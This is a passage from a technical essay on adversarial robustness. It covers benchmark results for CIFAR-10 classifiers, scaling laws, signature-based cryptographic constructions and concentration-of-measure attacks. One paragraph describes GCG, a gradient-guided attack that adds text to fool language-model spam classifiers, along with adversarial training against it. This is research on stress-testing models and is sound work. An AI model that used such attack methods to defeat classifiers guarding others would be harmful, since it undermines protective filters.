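| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record of 75.28% for a modified version of this network, but RobustBench reports that a stronger attack lowers that score to 73.10%. All these figures are upper bounds, because an attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. One network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators tested it on adversarial examples made for a related network.

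Other benchmarks are harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and the same budget, the best figure on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and half the budget, Bunzel's average over 30 defended networks is 46.69%.

All of these figures are far above chance. Even the 2018 network was right more than four times as often as random guessing, so the literal prediction had already failed for CIFAR-10 when the thesis was published. Bubeck and colleagues knew that accuracy was "below 50%" rather than at the chance level of 10%, and they presented their construction as evidence that a barrier is possible.

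The strong claim could still hold if only some photographs are hard. If a fraction $q$ of the images behaved like the cryptographic tasks and the rest were easy, a fast learner would classify at most a fraction $1-q+q/10$ of all the images correctly under attack. The rise in accuracy from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% therefore lowers the largest possible $q$ from 62% to 29%, provided that no much stronger attack is found.

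### How well do people do?

Some of the remaining errors are not really errors, because people misclassify the altered images too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper behind the 2024 record, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed the 2,629 altered test images that their network got wrong to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. The people got about 64% right on average. If they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

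Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer showed the object named by its label. An image counted as valid if two of the four viewers named the label correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Truth proximity fails for these images, but the leaderboard's corrupted-input loss still counts any answer other than "horse" as wrong after the attack has turned the horse into something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

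The human figure is rough because it comes from only three colleagues, who already knew the subject. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, and a similar search for changes that fool people might lower their accuracy.

### What more computation buys

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grows with scale. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, from image generators of varying quality. Training used adversarial examples found by a ten-step search, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. For perfect synthetic data, the loss they fitted is

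$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. They estimate that accuracy levels off near 90%, close to their figure for people.

More computation does improve robustness. The 2024 record took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Matching human performance, about 17 percentage points higher, would take about $10^{30}$, nearly a billion times more. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

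The amount of computation $C$ is proportional to $ND$. For a given $C$, the loss is lowest when $N$ grows like $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D$ like $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, so that

$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-s},\qquad s=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If $s$ were 0.1, for example, halving the excess loss would take about a thousand times as much computation. The amount of computation is still polynomial in $1/(L-E)$, so the learner is efficient by the usual definition, even though running it to the end is infeasible in practice.

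The best defence of the thesis that computational barriers explain why real networks are fooled is that the barrier could be a trade-off between running time and accuracy, in which each further point of robust accuracy takes many times more computation than the last. Degwekar and colleagues deliberately leave such trade-offs aside, but the CIFAR-10 measurements look like one.

But the defence gives up most of what the constructions prove. None of them yields a gradual curve, and such a curve can have other causes, including a shortage of data, since each extra image in these experiments also requires extra computation. The curve is also an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude. Because the fitted formula contains only power laws and a constant, a small core of hard images would have been absorbed into the constant $E$.

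A better test would measure how the required computation grows with input size, since CIFAR-10 images come in only one size. The test could train models on the same photographs at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, with the same classes and perturbation budget, and record the computation needed to reach a fixed robust accuracy, such as 70%. If each doubling multiplied the computation by about the same factor, that would suggest polynomial growth, while a factor that kept increasing would support the thesis. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet wouldn't isolate the effect of size, because the classes and perturbation budget also differ.

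Text classifiers also improve with robust training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose the text it adds. The study measured how much computation the defence needed, including the search for adversarial examples, to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less. Relative to the computation used for their original training, larger models needed less. No model reached that rate by training on a weaker attack that inserts random text. So training against a strong attack works here, which the cryptographic tasks rule out, although a search longer than the test's 128 steps might succeed more often.

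### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

These constructions don't explain why ordinary training leaves a network with 0% accuracy under attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the image. Ordinary training picks up these patterns because they are useful.

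The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set is full of mislabelled pictures. A fresh network trained only on this set got 63.3% of unaltered test images right when the wrong classes were random. It got 43.7% right when the wrong class was always the next one in a fixed order, so that the visible object was consistently paired with the wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs.

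These patterns resemble the label bit, since both are genuine clues that a small change destroys. Unlike with photographs, though, no fast learner can use the rest of the input in the cryptographic tasks. Ilyas and colleagues tested what a network can learn from the rest of a photograph by rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave a network that was right on about 85% of unaltered test images. When the attacker could change each image by up to 0.25 in the $\ell_2$ norm, it was still right on about 48%, compared with about 4% for a network trained normally on the original images.

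So a fast learner can use what is left of a photograph. However, the adversarially trained network had already found the robust patterns, and the rebuilt images may show them more clearly than photographs do. The experiment is good evidence that robust patterns exist and can be learned, but weak evidence about how much computation it takes to find them.

If this account is right, a robust network gives up useful clues and should do worse on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 defended networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the networks were compared with a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the average drop ranges from 4 to 14 points across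 the benchmarks.

A robust network that lost no accuracy on unaltered images would count against this account. The 2024 record holder comes fairly close, at 93.68% against 94.78% for the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. But it is a much larger network, its training used 300 million synthetic images, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. There is strong evidence that fragile patterns explain why ordinary networks fail, but it doesn't explain why robust patterns take so much data and computation to learn.

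### Do robust classifiers need larger networks?

Nakkiran's construction with a function that is hard only for small networks suggests another obstacle: the networks in use might be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result of this kind that needs no hard function. They consider $n$ training examples with noisy labels in $d$ dimensions, and a network with $p$ weights that fits those labels more closely than the noise should allow. For a broad family of distributions, the output of the network must change steeply somewhere, with a slope of at least about

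$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Roughly $n$ weights are enough to fit the labels, but about $nd$ are needed to fit them smoothly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million weights would have a slope of at least 10 somewhere, while one with 154 million could keep its slope near 1.

Larger networks are harder to fool in practice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that making a model ten times larger lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4%, while using ten times more training data lowered it by 3.2%. But some of its attacks, such as random perturbations and geometric masks, are much weaker than a search for each network's worst case.

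Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59%, about one point more than an earlier network with 267 million weights that used the same computation. The smaller network did better because they spent the computation on more training images instead. Under their fitted law, weights and images should grow at roughly the same rate. The result of Bubeck and Sellke applies only loosely to these networks, which see most of their synthetic images once and so have little chance to memorise noise. It also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights can still be fragile. The need for larger networks is probably part of what makes robustness hard to achieve, but not the main explanation.

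### Gradient training that settles on fragile networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) gave a different reason why ordinary training fails. They studied two-layer networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs. Among the networks that fit such data, gradient training tends towards those that separate the labels with the smallest possible weights. They proved that these networks are not robust, even when robust networks fit the same data, and that adding more units doesn't help. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for clustered data, where the trained network also does well on new, unaltered inputs.

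A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs sit at $k$ perpendicular centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt d$, and centre $\mu_i$ has label $y_i=\pm1$. The weights $w=\sum_i y_i\mu_i$ give centre $\mu_j$ the score $y_jd$, so every label is right. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{kd}$, and an attacker who moves against $w$ therefore reaches the boundary after a distance of

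$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, this is 10. But any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that assigns the label of the nearest centre tolerates any change up to about 70. The linear rule is fragile because it adds up evidence from all the centres, so an attacker can move a little against all of them at once.

Computation is no obstacle in this example, since a learner can store the centres and compare distances. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had found a similar mismatch in experiments. They trained networks to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre, and the networks had adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a simple rule based on the length of the input solves this task robustly. Networks can therefore be fragile on tasks where robust learning is easy, so their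 fragility alone is not evidence of a computational barrier.

The best support for this explanation would be a different training method that makes networks robust on the same data with little extra computation. Adversarial training only partly meets this description. By 2018 it had raised accuracy on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 44%, so the objective used in ordinary training causes much of the initial failure. But the theorems concern ordinary training, and they don't explain the gap that remains after adversarial training or why closing it takes so much computation.

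### Classes that fill the space of images

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the network's gradient until the network is confident, then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class spread over only 10 to 20. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

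A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a random point in a $D$-dimensional cube and a flat set of dimension $d$. If the set extends far enough, their formula gives an expected squared distance between the two of about $(D-d)/6$. With $D=3{,}072$, that is about 509 for a set with 20 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060. A real class region has limited extent, which adds to the distance, but the squared distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid is still about a tenth of that to a low-dimensional one.

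They predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, and confirmed this across 18 networks. The class regions of the most robust networks still have about 250 dimensions, but a few have between 80 and 140, and samples from those start to look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

The correlation is clear, but it may partly reflect the method. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the test images they classify correctly. A 90% confidence threshold therefore selects unusual images for a robust network and ordinary ones for a fragile network. More importantly, the finding describes fragile networks but doesn't explain why training produces them. A learner could fail to find low-dimensional classes because it lacks data or computation, or because its training method favours high-dimensional ones. The account would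 be much stronger if somebody trained networks directly for low-dimensional classes and found that they became robust with less computation than adversarial training needs. It would be weaker if the dimension fell and the robust accuracy didn't rise.

### How much is left for a computational barrier to explain?

Under attack, the 2024 network misclassifies 26.29% of the CIFAR-10 test images. This includes the 6.32% it misclassifies without an attack and the 7.27% for which the altered picture no longer shows the object in its label. These two groups may overlap, so the network recognises between 12.7% and 19% of the test images only until somebody alters them, while people can still recognise them afterwards. If a barrier exists for CIFAR-10, its effect must appear in these images.

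The evidence leans towards robust learning being feasible but needing a lot of data and computation. Robust accuracy has risen with larger networks, more synthetic images and better generators, and the curve fitted to these results levels off at about human accuracy. The evidence is also compatible with the optimistic reading of Degwekar and colleagues' win-win theorem, that a better algorithm exists but nobody has found it. No experiment has shown robust accuracy staying at chance as resources grow, which is what the constructions describe.

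The standstill since 2024 is harder to interpret. Accuracy could be starting to plateau well below human level, or it may be only that nobody has tried the next step in scale, since Bartoldson and colleagues had warned that large gains from scale alone would be impractical. Spending a hundred times more computation on the same recipe would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stopped near 75% while people still recognised the altered images, a hard core would become a serious possibility, though researchers should look for a better algorithm before blaming the limits of computation. If accuracy kept rising along the fitted curve, what remains of the 2018 thesis would be a claim about how much computation robustness takes.

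## Can limiting the attacker's computing power make a classifier robust?

Limiting the attacker's computing power can make a fragile classifier robust, at least on tasks designed for the purpose. Robust risk counts every adversarial example, including those that would take a billion years to find. Cryptography has a weaker goal. A short key cannot hide a much longer message from an opponent with unlimited time, so cryptographers aim to hide it from opponents with limited time. Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that classifiers could benefit in the same way.

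### A game between a challenger and an attacker

Cryptographers usually define security through a game, and Garg's team defines robustness the same way. The attacker can flip at most $b$ bits of the input.

1. The challenger draws training examples, runs the learner on them and obtains a classifier $h$.
2. The challenger draws a fresh example $(x,y)$ and sends it to the attacker.
3. The attacker, who may query $h$ on any input and draw more examples, returns a string $x'$.

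In tamper detection, the classifier may output either a label or the symbol $\star$, which means that the input looks altered. If the attacker changes the input, it wins when $x'$ is within $b$ flips of $x$ and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor $\star$. If the attacker returns $x$ unchanged, it wins when $h(x)\neq y$, and here $\star$ counts as an error. Otherwise, a classifier could output $\star$ on every input and the attacker would never win. This is the corrupted-input loss, since $y$ is the label of the original input.

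The computational risk of a learner is the highest win probability of any bounded attacker. More precisely, it is at most $R$ if, for every polynomial $s(n)$, attackers of size $s(n)$ win with probability at most $R$ plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$. Removing the limit on size gives the risk against unbounded attackers, and the ordinary risk is the win probability of an attacker that always returns $x$. RobustBench's accuracy under attack is one minus the win rate of a single attacker, AutoAttack.

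An experiment can refute a claim of low computational risk. If the learner and the example generator are both efficient, then so is the challenger, and anyone with a better attack can demonstrate it by playing the game. Suppose a developer claims a computational risk of 5% and an attacker wins 80 of 1,000 rounds. If the claim were true, an attacker would win that many rounds in fewer than one in 3,000 such experiments. Cryptographers call such a claim falsifiable, a notion due to Moni Naor.

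A claim of robustness against unbounded attackers can be false without anyone being able to show it, because adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to find. An experiment at one input size also cannot refute a claim about all polynomial-time attackers. In practice the claim needs specific numbers, such as an adversarial risk of 5% against attackers that use at most $10^{15}$ operations. The definition also has a version with concrete bounds like these.

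### Signing the input

The first construction takes any task with a fragile classifier $h$, which errs with probability $\alpha$ on unaltered inputs but far more often when a computationally unbounded attacker can make up to $b$ flips. It attaches a digital signature to every input. The new classifier answers $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and refuses otherwise.

In the simplest version, one secret key signs all inputs, but this causes two problems. The classifier needs the matching verification key, and a learner is supposed to receive nothing except examples. (If extra information were allowed, the learner could simply receive a robust classifier.) Also, nobody without the secret key could generate examples. Garg's team therefore creates a fresh pair of keys for each input and includes the verification key $vk$ in the input. This allows a new attack, in which the attacker replaces $vk$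 with a key of its own and signs whatever it likes. To prevent this, they store the key in an error-correcting code $C$. An input and the new classifier are then

$$\big(x,\;\sigma,\;C(vk)\big),\qquad h'(x,\sigma,c)=\begin{cases}h(x)&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is valid for }x\text{ under the key decoded from }c,\\ \star&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an attacker flips too few bits to change the decoded key, changing only the signature leads to the same answer or a refusal. Changing $x$ requires forging a valid signature for the new string under the old key.

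For the proof, suppose a bounded attacker wins with probability $\alpha+\gamma$. It can win without changing $x$ only when $h$ errs on $x$, which has probability $\alpha$. In every other win, it forges a signature. A forger could therefore ask for a signature on a random $x$, build the input, run the attacker on it and succeed with probability at least $\gamma$. So $\gamma$ must be tiny if the signatures are secure. The scheme only has to be secure for one signature per key, and one-way functions are enough to build such a scheme. The classifier contains no secret, so publishing its code would not help the attacker.

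Suppose, for example, that $x$ has 10,000 bits, $h$ misclassifies 1% of unaltered inputs, and an unbounded attacker can fool it on 90% of inputs by flipping 20 bits. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 256-bit verification keys and 512-bit signatures. A combination of standard Reed–Solomon and Reed–Muller codes stores the key in 8,192 bits and corrects any 1,024 flips.

- A bounded attacker with 1,024 flips wins on at most 1% of inputs, plus its chance of forging a signature. The best known methods of forgery on ordinary computers take roughly $2^{128}$ steps, or ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.
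- An unbounded attacker flips 20 bits of $x$, computes a valid signature for the result and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 532 flips and succeeds on 90% of inputs.

A codeword sixteen times as long would correct sixteen times as many flips, while the unbounded attacker would still need only 532. In the theorem, the key grows in proportion to $n$, the length of the codeword, so forging becomes harder as $n$ grows. If exponentially hard one-way functions exist, the signature's length can be polylogarithmic in $n$, meaning some fixed power of $\log n$. For $n$ equal to a million, $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 400. A bounded attacker therefore needs a number of flips proportional to $n$, while an unbounded one needs only $b$ plus a polylogarithmic number. Short signatures matter only for this comparison, and a defender would lose nothing by using longer ones, which force the unbounded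 attacker to make more flips.

Refusing to classify an input can cause problems that the game does not account for. Flipping any single bit of $x$ invalidates the signature, so an attacker who can change only one bit can make the classifier refuse every input. Noise on a cable can have the same effect. A spam filter could hold refused messages for a person to read, but a car that reads traffic signs has to act even when its classifier refuses.

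### A classifier that must always answer

In the second construction, the classifier cannot refuse to label an input. The label depends on whether the input contains a valid signature, rather than coming from an existing task. An input consists of an encoded random string $C(x)$, $n$ copies of a block $\sigma$, and an encoded verification key $C(vk)$. If the label is 1, $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $x$. If the label is 0, $\sigma$ is a random string that is not a valid signature of $x$. Both labels are equally likely, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the $n$ blocks is a valid signature.

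The code protects $x$ and $vk$ from any changes within the budget. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker must corrupt all $n$ copies of the signature, which takes at least $n$ flips, but to turn a 0 into a 1, it only needs to insert one valid signature. A bounded attacker cannot do this, so the computational risk is almost zero. An unbounded attacker can do it by overwriting a single block, so it can make the classifier wrong on every input with label 0, which raises the risk to $1/2$. With the codes and signatures from the previous example, an input has about 4.2 million bits. A bounded attacker fails with 1,024 flips, while an unbounded one succeeds with at most 512.

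However, the gap disappears if the classifier outputs 1 only when more than half of the blocks are valid. An attacker with 1,024 flips can alter at most 1,024 of the 8,192 blocks, so it can't change the majority, however much time it has. The large risk against unbounded attackers therefore comes from accepting a single valid block, and isn't inherent to the task.

### When no fast learner can do better

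The paper acknowledges that its two constructions compare attackers on particular classifiers and do not rule out better classifiers. It also explains why we can't expect to rule out every robust classifier for natural tasks: if people classify altered pictures correctly, then a person is a robust classifier. But there could still be a task on which every *fast* learner produces a classifier that unbounded attackers can fool. The tasks with a label bit fill this gap, because no fast learner becomes robust on them.

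The signatures from the first construction can be added to the task of Degwekar and colleagues that hides a pseudorandom function inside a code, with the codeword lengthened to 8,192 bits so that the classifier with the secret key tolerates 1,024 flips. A fast learner can then output the simplest rule, which checks the signature and reads the label bit. This rule never errs on unaltered inputs, and a bounded attacker cannot change the label bit without triggering a refusal. An unbounded attacker, however, can erase the label bit with one flip and forge a signature with at most 512 more. The classifier must then evaluate the pseudorandom function without its key.

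| Classifier | Risk against bounded attackers, 1,024 flips | Risk against unbounded attackers, 1,024 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature, then read the label bit | About 0 | 1 |
| Best that any fast learner can find | About 0 | About 1/2 |
| Decode and use the secret key | 0 | 0 |

Garg's team states that every fast learner has a risk close to 1 against unbounded attackers. This is impossible with two equally likely labels, because a classifier that always gives the same answer errs on only half of the inputs. The correct figure is $1/2$. Combining many independent inputs into one and asking for all their labels at once would bring the risk close to 1.

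*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes the 2019 result as a case in which no classifier is robust against unbounded attackers. The theorems establish less than this, as the last row of the table shows. The limit on the attacker matters here because the learner's time is limited too. With unlimited time, the learner could find the key and would not need the signatures.

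### A gap requires hard problems

The security of digital signatures rests on an unproven assumption, and some such assumption is unavoidable. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* proves that if a classifier is noticeably more robust against computationally bounded attackers than against unbounded ones, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. The theorem applies if the learner is efficient, an efficient program can generate examples, and it is easy to check whether an altered input is within the attacker's budget.

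The proof turns the search for adversarial examples into a satisfiability problem. An efficient program trains a classifier $h$, draws a fresh example $(x,y)$ and writes down a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some altered version $x'$ of $x$ fools $h$. The Cook–Levin theorem provides this formula because a fast program can check any proposed $x'$. Any satisfying assignment encodes an adversarial example. If an adversarial example exists for half of the inputs, but bounded attackers find one for at most 10% of them, then half of the formulas are satisfiable and no fast solver can solve more than 10% of all the formulas.

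This is only weakly hard, since some formulas have no solution and some are easy. Two further steps make the puzzles strongly hard:

1. Combine 1,000 formulas into a single puzzle that asks for solutions to at least 300 of them. About 500 are satisfiable, and the probability that fewer than 300 are is below $e^{-80}$, so the puzzle almost certainly has a solution. Suppose a fast solver solved such puzzles with probability $p$. Somebody with one formula to solve could hide it at a random place among 999 others, and the solver would solve it with probability at least $0.3p$. This cannot exceed 0.1, so $p$ is at most $1/3$.
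2. Ask for solutions to many such puzzles at once. All of them almost certainly have solutions, while the probability that a fast solver succeeds on every one becomes negligible. Andrew Yao's argument for strengthening weak one-way functions proves this.

Consequently, proving unconditionally that limited computing power stops an attacker in this sense would also prove that P does not equal NP, which is an open problem. The program that generates a puzzle knows $h$, $x$ and $y$ but not the adversarial example, so the proof gives hard puzzles without their solutions and does not establish that one-way functions exist.

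Limiting an attacker's computing power does not necessarily make a classifier more robust, even if finding the best attack is hard in the worst case. Finding the best attack on a quadratic classifier can be as hard as the maximum cut problem, but a fast attacker may still find good attacks on typical inputs.

### Smaller models against weaker attackers

In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers and Mingyuan Wang study how limits on the learner's and attacker's computing power affect the size of a model, measured by the number of bits the learner stores. They prove two results, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

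The first result is that fast learners may need larger models than slow learners, and still larger ones to be robust. Suppose the label of an input $m$ is the parity of the bits of $m$ selected by a secret string $P$. If $P$ is truly random and the model stores far fewer bits than $P$ has, much of $P$ remains unknown, so the model can do little better than guess the label. Now let a pseudorandom generator produce $P$ from a short seed. A slow learner can find the seed and store only that. If a fast learner could also succeed with a small model, its success would distinguish $P$ from a truly random string, which no fast algorithm should be able to do.

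For robustness, the construction adds a second secret string $Q$, also generated from a short seed. Each input contains $m$ itself and an encoding of $m$ to which $Q$ has been added. On unaltered inputs, the learner can ignore the encoding. The attacker overwrites the plain copy of $m$, much as it would erase a label bit, and adds some noise to the encoding. A model that stores $Q$ can subtract it and decode $m$, but a model that stores too little of $Q$ cannot distinguish the attacked input from a random string.

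The sizes below are for seeds of 1,000 bits, a $P$ of a million bits and a $Q$ of a billion bits. The figures for fast learners are correct up to constant factors, except those for robustness, which are correct up to a logarithmic factor.

| Goal | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | 1,000 bits | A million bits |
| Robustness | 2,000 bits | A billion bits |

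Fast robust learning is possible here, unlike in the tasks with a hidden pseudorandom function. Each unaltered example directly reveals some bits of $Q$, and the learner can find $P$ by solving linear equations.

The inputs can be short even though the secrets are long, because each input includes a small random seed that selects which bits of $P$ and $Q$ it uses. This method comes from the bounded-storage model of cryptography, which limits an opponent's memory rather than its computing time. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) had already connected that model with robust classification. In its task, a small classifier can be robust if the learner knows at training time which measure of change the attacker will use.

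The second result is that weaker attackers may allow smaller models. The label is now a random bit $b$, and the input contains three encoded parts: a verification key, the bit $b$ with its signature, and a copy of $b$ masked by a secret string $S$. The code for the signed bit allows list decoding, which returns every message whose encoding is close to a damaged string. The attacker may alter more than half of the symbols in that codeword, so the code alone cannot determine the original message. The classifier outputs the bit on the list that has a valid signature. A computationally bounded attacker cannot put a second validly signed bit on the list. The classifier stores nothing and needs no training data.

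An unbounded attacker can forge a signature on the opposite bit and replace a random half of the original codeword's symbols with those of the forged codeword. The result is equally close to both codewords and contains no information about which bit was the original. Only the masked copy still determines the correct answer, and reading it requires $S$. If $S$ has a million bits, every model that stores at most half a million errs on more than a third of the inputs, however long the learner runs. Changing the rule, for example by taking a majority vote, can't avoid this. A model that stores $S$ is robust to both bounded and unbounded attackers, so in this task, assuming that attackers are bounded saves a million bits of storage.

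Garg and colleagues suggest that the first result may help explain why small networks have lower robust accuracy than large ones even when they could represent equally good classifiers. They note that it is unknown whether this happens outside constructed tasks. One test would be to train a small network to imitate a large robust one. If the imitation were about as robust as the original, while the same small network trained directly on the data was much less robust, small robust networks would exist and the usual training would be failing to find them. If the imitation failed, the test would be inconclusive.

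### Does the protection belong to the classifier?

The first construction leaves the learned classifier $h$ as fragile as it was. The protection comes from the signature, which the data's producer must attach, and from a check that runs before the input reaches $h$. Anybody can create a pair of keys, so a valid signature shows only that the input has not changed since somebody signed it. A spammer can sign their own messages. If a camera signs its photographs, someone can put stickers on a stop sign before the photograph is taken, and the signature will still be valid.

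A data owner who can add an encoded key to every input can more simply add check bits for the input itself. The classifier can then repair an altered input instead of refusing it, and even attackers with unlimited computing power fail. A BCH code needs about 15,400 check bits to protect 10,000 bits against 1,024 flips, compared with 8,704 bits for the signature and the encoded key. Cryptography saves some space, and the saving grows slowly with the length of the input, but robustness does not require it here.

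*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* gives three replies to the objection that its result is ad hoc and might have no bearing on practical problems such as image classification. First, it was the first work to prove that computational hardness could help robust learning. Second, the number of ways to alter a long input is exponential, so attackers with limited and unlimited time might get very different results on natural tasks too. Third, some trained networks seem to resist attacks better than anyone can certify, perhaps because certificates have to cover attackers with unlimited time. Certificates against attackers with limited time might then give better guarantees for existing networks.

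The first point is right, and it is enough for an existence proof. The second is weak, because a large search space can still be easy to search. An attacker on a linear classifier, for example, also has exponentially many options but can find the best one in a single step. Signatures are hard to forge because the check returns only yes or no, and an almost valid signature looks no better than a random one. A neural network reveals far more, since its scores change gradually with the input and an attacker can use their gradient to choose which way to move.

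The third point is an empirical conjecture that researchers could test on small networks. For a small enough network, exact solvers can determine which test images have an adversarial example within the budget, and researchers could compare that count with the number of images on which fast attacks succeed. If the two agree, the network's robustness does not depend on the attacker's limited computing power, and the missing certificates reflect weak proof methods. A gap that grew with the size of the network and persisted under better attacks would be the first sign of computational robustness in a trained model. Unlike the signature constructions, the model would still have no reduction from a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades.

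## When does limiting the attacker not help?

Limiting the attacker's computing power does not help if the coordinates of the input are statistically independent, the classifier makes some errors on unaltered inputs, and the attacker may change somewhat more than $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ coordinates. Adversarial examples then exist for almost every input, and a polynomial-time attacker can find them.

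### Small error regions that are close to everything

Suppose a classifier errs only on a region that contains 1% of all inputs. If the inputs have many independent coordinates, nearly all of them are close to that region, whereas nearly all points on a line segment are far from its leftmost 1%. For example, take strings of 10,000 random bits, and let the region be the 1% with the fewest 1s. The number of 1s averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so strings in the region have fewer than about 4,884. A typical string is only about 116 bit flips away from the region, and 99% of all strings are within about 233. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that no region of the same size has fewer strings within a given number of flips.

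Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. When the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, for example, 99% of points lie within Euclidean distance 4.65 of any given region of probability 1%. This distance doesn't grow with the dimension, although a typical point in 10,000 dimensions is about 100 from the origin.

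Under the exact-in-the-ball loss, the attacker only has to reach the error region, so concentration implies a lower bound on robust risk for any classifier with a given ordinary risk. This bound does not apply to a classifier that never errs, which has no error region.

This argument shows that adversarial examples exist, but not how to find them. Suppose the error region contains every string of 10,000 bits that agrees with a secret pattern in at least 5,000 places, and the attacker starts with a string that agrees in 4,950. The attacker can reach the region with 50 flips, but only if all 50 are among the 5,050 positions that disagree. Fifty random positions satisfy this with probability about $10^{-15}$.

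### An attack that changes one coordinate at a time

Perhaps, then, a bounded attacker would fail where an unbounded one succeeds. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that it would not if the coordinates are independent. Their attacker may ask for the classifier's answer and the true label of any string, and may draw fresh inputs. If the classifier's ordinary risk is a constant $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the error to $1-\delta$ in polynomial time by changing on average at most

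$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

coordinates.

The attacker goes through the coordinates from left to right. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier errs if the coordinates so far stay as they are and the rest are drawn at random. At the start $p$ equals $\varepsilon$, and at the end it is 0 or 1, because nothing is left to draw. The attacker can estimate $p$ by filling in the remaining coordinates many times and counting the errors. It then chooses a small threshold $t$ and treats each coordinate as follows:

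1. If some value of the coordinate would raise $p$ by at least $t$, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the coordinate's own value would lower $p$ by at least $t$, replace it with the value that makes $p$ largest.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

The coordinates that the attacker leaves alone each move $p$ by less than $t$, and on average they do not lower it. Together they act like a random walk of at most $n$ steps, which typically strays by about $t\sqrt n$. If $t$ is well below $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, the walk almost never falls from $\varepsilon$ to 0, so $p$ ends at 1 and the classifier errs. Each change the attacker makes gains at least $t$ on average, either by raising $p$ or by preventing a drop. Since $p$ can't rise by more than 1, the attacker makes at most about $1/t$ changes on average, which is of order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$.

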